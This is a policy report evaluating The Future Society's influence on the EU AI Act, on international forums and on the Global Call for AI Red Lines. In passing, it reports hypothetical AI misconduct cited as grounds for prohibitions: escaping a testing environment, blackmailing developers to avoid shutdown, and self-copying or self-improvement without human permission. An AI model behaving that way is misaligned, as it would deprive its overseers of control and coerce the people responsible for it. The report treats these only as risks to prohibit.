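Since 2025 TFS has concentrated on a newer problem, how the Act applies to AI agents, which are systems that can carry out tasks such as browsing websites or running software with some independence. TFS researcher Robin Staes-Polet described them as general-purpose models with added "scaffolding", the software that lets a model use tools and act. *Governing AI Agents Under the EU AI Act* (Staes-Polet, 2025) explains that two parts of the Act can apply at once. Chapter V covers the underlying model, and Chapter III covers the complete agent if its use is high-risk. TFS matched possible safeguards to the relevant articles and to the companies responsible for each safeguard, from the model's developer to the business that deploys the agent.

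The European Commission reads the law in much the same way. In *How are AI agents addressed within AI Act*, it says that an agent will typically contain a general-purpose model and count as an AI system, although the Act does not legally define an agent. This agreement is weak evidence of influence, since any careful reader of the Act could reach the same conclusion.

By May 2026 TFS's staff were more critical. In *The EU AI Act is Not Ready for Agents*, Gardhouse and Oueslati pointed to harm that arises only when several agents interact. For example, a group of trading agents could destabilise a market even if each followed reasonable instructions. The code recognises this kind of risk, but Gardhouse and Oueslati found no guidance in it on reducing the risk or on whether model providers are responsible for it. There is no public sign yet that the AI Office has changed the code or its guidance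 in response.

TFS can also influence the Act's implementation through technical standards. Moës represents Belgium on committees including JTC 21, which writes European standards to support the Act, according to SCAI's *Nicolas Moes* (2025). Because of that national role, any effect he has there is not attributable to TFS alone.

### Who deserves credit, and whether the rules are good

Outside writers usually discuss civil society as a whole and rarely mention TFS by name. According to *Aiming for AI Interoperability* (2026), NGOs were well placed to influence AI rules in late 2022 and had an "essential advocacy role" in setting out the values behind them. The paper describes civil society as more isolated since then, because governments and companies have withdrawn from joint work on AI rules.

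The timing of some early proposals supports the case that civil society influenced the Act. *General Purpose AI and the AI Act* (2022), by the Future of Life Institute, one of TFS's funders, recommended changes to draft articles on general-purpose AI six months before the release of ChatGPT. The subject was on the agenda before ChatGPT made it widely known. But this is better evidence of the institute's influence than of TFS's.

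Other accounts give more weight to officials and events. The think tank CFG attributes the change to regulators, who noticed that systems such as ChatGPT have no single intended purpose, and to the "intense debate" that followed. The two explanations can both be true, since ChatGPT gave lawmakers a reason to act and groups that had already studied the problem could offer them workable designs. Any influence TFS had was more likely on the design of the rules than on the decision to have them.

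TFS would deserve credit for that only if the rules are good. Google warned in 2023 that research was too young to support clear tiers, and that the proposed thresholds might be poor measures of risk. TFS had partly conceded the point by treating computation as a temporary measure. Stanford CRFM proposed instead that strict duties begin once a model had a significant impact on society. That would follow actual use more closely, but regulators would have to wait until a model was widespread, whereas they can apply a computation threshold before its release.

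Hugging Face's *EU AI Act* (2025), a commentary from a company that hosts open AI models, objected that the code's third draft had kept two of the most problematic categories of systemic risk while weakening transparency, to the disadvantage of smaller developers. AI Frontiers' commentary, by contrast, expected the final safety chapter to push leading companies towards measurably safer practices.

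The legal scholars Gstrein, Haleem and Zwitter raised a broader concern in *General-purpose AI regulation and the European Union AI Act* (2024). They welcomed regulating before harm occurs, but questioned whether the EU could enforce the rules, keep them up to date and give them democratic legitimacy. Chatham House's *The EU’s new AI code of practice has its critics* (2025) partly answers the concern about legitimacy, praising the drafting of the code as transparent and inclusive. Enforcement is harder to assess, because the AI Office has had its powers over new models only since August 2026.

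## The Future Society's work in international forums and with governments

TFS's international work has produced many meetings, consultations and signatures, but few results that anyone can trace to it. Its most prominent effort is a 2025 call for governments to agree on "red lines" for AI by the end of 2026. They have not yet done so. Several governments and senior UN officials have asked for stronger controls since September 2026, but there is no evidence that the call prompted them. The clearest result is that Rwanda, one of three governments TFS advised on national AI strategy, adopted a policy in 2023.

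### The Athens Roundtable

TFS and ELONtech, a European law and technology group, founded the Athens Roundtable on AI and the Rule of Law in 2019 under the auspices of the Greek presidency, according to The Future Society's *Fourth Edition of The Athens Roundtable Program*. STOA (2021), the European Parliament's panel on science and technology, also names the standards arm of the engineering association IEEE as a founder. The Roundtable's stated aims are to protect fundamental rights and democracy through international dialogue and to design practical projects for trustworthy AI, particularly in courts and legal compliance.

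By late 2022, after three editions, the event had drawn more than 3,600 participants by TFS's count. Online access explains much of that number. The third edition, in December 2021, was entirely online, according to the Council of Europe, which co-hosted it. The 2022 edition reportedly drew over 1,000 people from 112 countries, but this figure still needs confirmation. The December 2024 edition in Paris had 135 participants in person and 830 online. ECNL, a nonprofit law centre that took part, reported over 100 participants in Paris, which is consistent with the in-person figure. The 2025 edition in London had 140 participants. A search found no 2026 edition, but there may be one.

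The guests often have real authority. The speakers announced in The Future Society's *The Fifth Edition of the Athens Roundtable to Take Place in Washington*, for the 2023 edition at George Washington University, included Dragoș Tudorache, one of the European Parliament's two lead negotiators on the AI Act. The event ended about a week before the political agreement on the Act. In London, the speakers included the UN's envoy for digital technologies, an adviser from the European Commission's AI Office and a policy lead from the AI developer Anthropic. Vilas Dhar, president of the Patrick J. McGovern Foundation, which has funded TFS and co-hosted the 2023 edition, also spoke.

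In 2020 the organisers asked how judges, lawyers and citizens could know when to trust an AI system, and whether standards and certificates would help. By 2025 the focus had shifted to the most advanced models, prohibitions on unacceptable risks ("red lines"), and preparation for serious accidents. Two closed-door sessions in London dealt with red lines and accident preparation. According to The Future Society, participants wanted common rules for reporting AI incidents, secure ways to share information about them, and early warning systems. They also thought a run of incidents could show that a system is approaching a red line or that a new one is needed.

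The Roundtable's direct products are reports and recommendations, and there is no known law, institution or government decision that officials attribute to it. The 2024 edition is the best place to look for one, because its participants set out to propose specific deliverables for the AI Action Summit that France hosted two months later. Comparing those proposals with the summit's results would show whether any were carried out, but not whether the Roundtable was the reason.

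### A course for judges and advice on national strategies

TFS also helped UNESCO, the UN agency for education, science and culture, develop a free online course on AI and the rule of law for judges, prosecutors and other people who work in the justice system. Enrolments would show only that people wanted the course, and there is no known study of whether courts changed their procedures or judges handled AI evidence differently after the training.

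Work on national strategies can produce results more directly, because a government can adopt the text. TFS advised Rwanda, Ghana and Tunisia, and Rwanda's cabinet approved a national AI policy in April 2023. The approval does not show how much of the policy came from TFS, since ministries and other advisers also contribute to such documents, or whether Rwanda has funded and carried out the policy.

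The other two cases are less clear. Ghana had a draft strategy in 2022, intended to cover the decade to 2033. Ghana's government would need to confirm the strategy's current status, and Tunisia's would need to confirm what it did with TFS's advice. Until they do, the work in both countries can be counted only as activity, not as a policy result.

### The consultation for the Paris summit

In late 2024 TFS helped to consult the public and experts before the AI Action Summit of February 2025. Five organisations ran the consultation, and TFS led only the expert part, according to TFS's *Citizens and Experts Unite*. The usual summary, that TFS reached over 10,000 citizens and 200 experts, therefore overstates its role. The experts came from universities, nonprofits, unions and scientific organisations.

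The citizens answered the online question "What are your ideas for shaping AI to serve the public good?" The *Report of the citizen consultation* (2024), published by the civic technology group Make.org, counts 11,661 participants. The organisers planned to pass the results to the summit's working groups. People chose whether to take part, so the answers show what interested participants wanted and cannot be taken as public opinion in any country.

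Citizens, experts and the 44 civil society organisations in a separate TFS survey all gave priority to clear, enforceable red lines for advanced AI. The survey was small, and organisations that already work on AI risks had the most reason to reply, so it is fair evidence of what such organisations agreed on but weak evidence about civil society as a whole.

The summit's main declaration did not adopt this idea, the consultation's most distinctive demand, even though the consultation had an official channel into the summit, which most advocacy groups lack. About 60 countries signed the declaration, but the United States and the United Kingdom did not. The signatories endorsed open, inclusive and trustworthy AI, wider access to the technology, and attention to its effects on jobs and energy use, but prohibited nothing. Many of the citizens' suggestions could be described as "inclusive", but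 the word is too general to trace to any of them.

### The call for red lines

Seven months later TFS took the same demand to the United Nations. Maria Ressa, a Nobel Peace Prize laureate, announced the Global Call for AI Red Lines at a high-level UN meeting on 22 September 2025. TFS, the French Center for AI Safety (CeSIA), and the Center for Human-Compatible AI at the University of California, Berkeley organised it with 20 partners, according to Global Call for AI Red Lines' *Former Heads of State, Nobel Laureates, and Thought Leaders Urge International Agreement* (2025). Niki Iliadis of TFS was one of the two lead organisers.

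The campaign defines a red line as a prohibition on a use or behaviour of AI that is too dangerous to permit under any circumstances. Examples might be giving an AI system the authority to launch nuclear weapons (a use) or a system copying or significantly improving itself without explicit human permission (a behaviour). The call asked governments to agree on such limits, with "robust enforcement mechanisms", by the end of 2026. The organisers envisage a treaty with a list of prohibitions, a means of verifying compliance and an independent body to oversee it. National regulators would license advanced systems and penalise violations.

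More than 200 prominent people and 70 organisations had signed by the launch, and the totals later passed 300 and 90. The signatories include the AI researchers Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, the economist Joseph Stiglitz and former Irish president Mary Robinson. OpenAI's chief scientist and Anthropic's chief information security officer also signed, as did the Chinese developer Z.ai.

But the campaign does not endorse any specific red line. It leaves the details to scientists and diplomats, which made it easier for people with different priorities to sign. The signatures therefore show wide support for having some limits, but not agreement on what they should be. This matters because some of the examples are much harder to turn into law than others. A ban on AI control of nuclear weapons is simple to state, but a ban on systems that persuade people better than human experts do would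 first require an agreed test of persuasion.

The organisers answer that agreement on the content is already emerging. At six workshops in five countries, according to the Global Call for AI Red Lines, the same six dangers came up independently:

- help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons
- loss of human control
- offensive cyber capabilities
- lethal autonomous weapons
- mass manipulation
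- harm to children

This evidence is weaker than it seems because the workshops were part of a single campaign and their participants had come to discuss red lines. It also concerns subjects, not thresholds, which are harder to negotiate.

The organisers also proposed a series of diplomatic steps, which make it possible to check the campaign's progress:

| Proposed step | Position in early December 2026 |
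|---|---|
| Willing countries promote red lines in the G7, G20 and BRICS | Leaders issued a joint call for control of AI, but it did not mention red lines |
| The UN's scientific panel on AI publishes a brief on red lines | No known brief |
| States endorse first red lines at the India summit in February 2026 | The organisers report a workshop there, but no endorsement |
| The UN's Global Dialogue in July 2026 produces a list of red lines | The Dialogue took place, with no known list |
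| A UN resolution or a ministerial statement opens the way to treaty talks by the end of 2026 | No known resolution or statement |

### How governments and the UN responded

Among officials, Volker Türk, the UN High Commissioner for Human Rights, came closest to repeating the call. On 7 September 2026 he asked the countries that develop AI or supply its components to agree on international red lines (Stanciuc, 2026, *UN rights chief calls for international red lines on AI*). He gave two examples of AI that is "too powerful": a system that escapes its testing environment, and one that blackmails its developers to avoid being turned off. A week later he wrote to governments and AI companies to ask for urgent action (The New Indian Express, 2026, *UN calls for 'urgent action' to rein in AI*).

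Türk's request matches the campaign's central demand, and Robinson, who signed the call, once held Türk's post. Neither fact shows that the campaign prompted the request. The idea also predates the campaign, since Chinese and Western scientists had proposed specific red lines at a meeting in Beijing in 2024.

Two weeks after Türk's speech, leaders and ministers from 20 countries and the president of the European Commission issued *A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models* (President of the Republic of Finland, 2026). They called for mandatory testing before release, independent evaluation and shared reporting of serious incidents. They also asked UN members to explore a new international institution that could set standards, enable verification and "convene states when capability thresholds are crossed". This last proposal comes closest to a red line, but it would have states meet after a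 threshold is crossed rather than ban crossing it. The leaders did not mention the campaign, and the United States and China were not among the countries represented.

The campaign's organisers say that representatives of seven countries and the EU attended its workshops. Of these, Canada, Denmark, Singapore and the European Commission later joined the leaders' call, while the United Kingdom, Brazil, India and Japan were not on its original list. The organisers do not name Finland or Norway, whose leaders initiated the call. By the test applied earlier to the AI Act, the timing and the access are consistent with the campaign having influenced the call, but the text supports this only partly and nobody involved has credited the campaign.

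TFS treated the main goal as unmet. On 24 September, it and CeSIA joined the nonprofit AI Safety Connect in the latter's *Statement on RSI 2026* (2026), which welcomed the leaders' call and urged governments to open negotiations "now". The three groups' first demand was narrower than the year before. They wanted limits on recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems improve themselves, until it can be done safely. Governments would replace the companies' own limits with a common threshold that independent experts could verify. By 28 September, 22 organisations and nine individuals had signed, far fewer than had backed the original call.

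In November, six countries, including France and Canada, went further by signing a declaration in Paris with ten companies, among them OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft. According to the Prime Minister of Canada's *Joint declaration on Paris call for AI safety and security* (2026), they committed to a common framework for evaluating advanced models and agreed to publish the non-sensitive findings in a standard format. The declaration credits several earlier efforts, including the leaders' call, but not the red lines campaign. TFS's founder, Nicolas Miailhe, signed for AI Safety Connect. His signature gives TFS a personal link to the declaration but does not show that TFS helped write it.

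On 23 November the UN held a special summit on AI safety in Barbados. Finland's minister Lulu Ranne said it had heeded the leaders' call, according to Telecompaper's *UN Special Summit on AI Safety stresses need for human-centric and well-governed*. The next day UN Secretary-General António Guterres asked the Security Council for common baselines for advanced AI and independent oversight, according to Xinhua's *UN chief calls for cooperation to set up guardrails for AI* (2026). These are signs of political movement, but they fall short of the enforceable prohibitions that TFS and its partners wanted by the end of the year.

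### Objections to forums and global agreements

One objection to international forums is that they discuss AI without constraining the people who build it. Türk made a version of this objection himself, saying, "The need for AI governance is widely acknowledged, but where is the action?" Computer Weekly's *AI Action Summit review* reported that critics of the Paris summit saw leaders endorse socially useful AI while pushing for deregulation, but it also reported agreement that the summit had made more room for competing visions of AI. Such meetings, including the Athens Roundtable, can at least present ideas to officials, though officials remain free to ignore them.

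Others question whose views the forums represent. Davies, in *A Citizens Track on AI Governance*, argues that global decisions will lack legitimacy and risk a public backlash unless people affected by AI can help shape them. The Paris consultation partly addresses this concern, since it reached far more people than a conference could. But it was held only once, before one summit, and Davies wants public participation to be a permanent part of how governments make these decisions. TFS's closed-door sessions are further from that standard, although privacy may help officials speak frankly.

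The most serious obstacle is political. US President Donald Trump told the UN General Assembly in September 2026 that his country "totally rejects any attempt to construct a globalist scheme" to control AI, according to Global Times' *World leaders call for stronger AI safeguards at UN General Assembly* (2026). This fits poorly with the campaign's list of leaders who have voiced support for binding international guardrails, which includes US Vice President JD Vance.

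The organisers point out that countries have made binding agreements without the largest military powers, such as the 1997 treaty banning landmines, and that rivals signed treaties on nuclear and biological weapons during the Cold War. The landmine precedent is less useful for AI, because a country that gives up its own mines removes a danger from its territory whatever others do, while a country that restricts AI is still exposed to models that companies develop elsewhere. Many of the leading developers are in the United States and China. The Cold War treaties are a better comparison, but they depended on the consent of the rival powers, which the campaign does not yet have.
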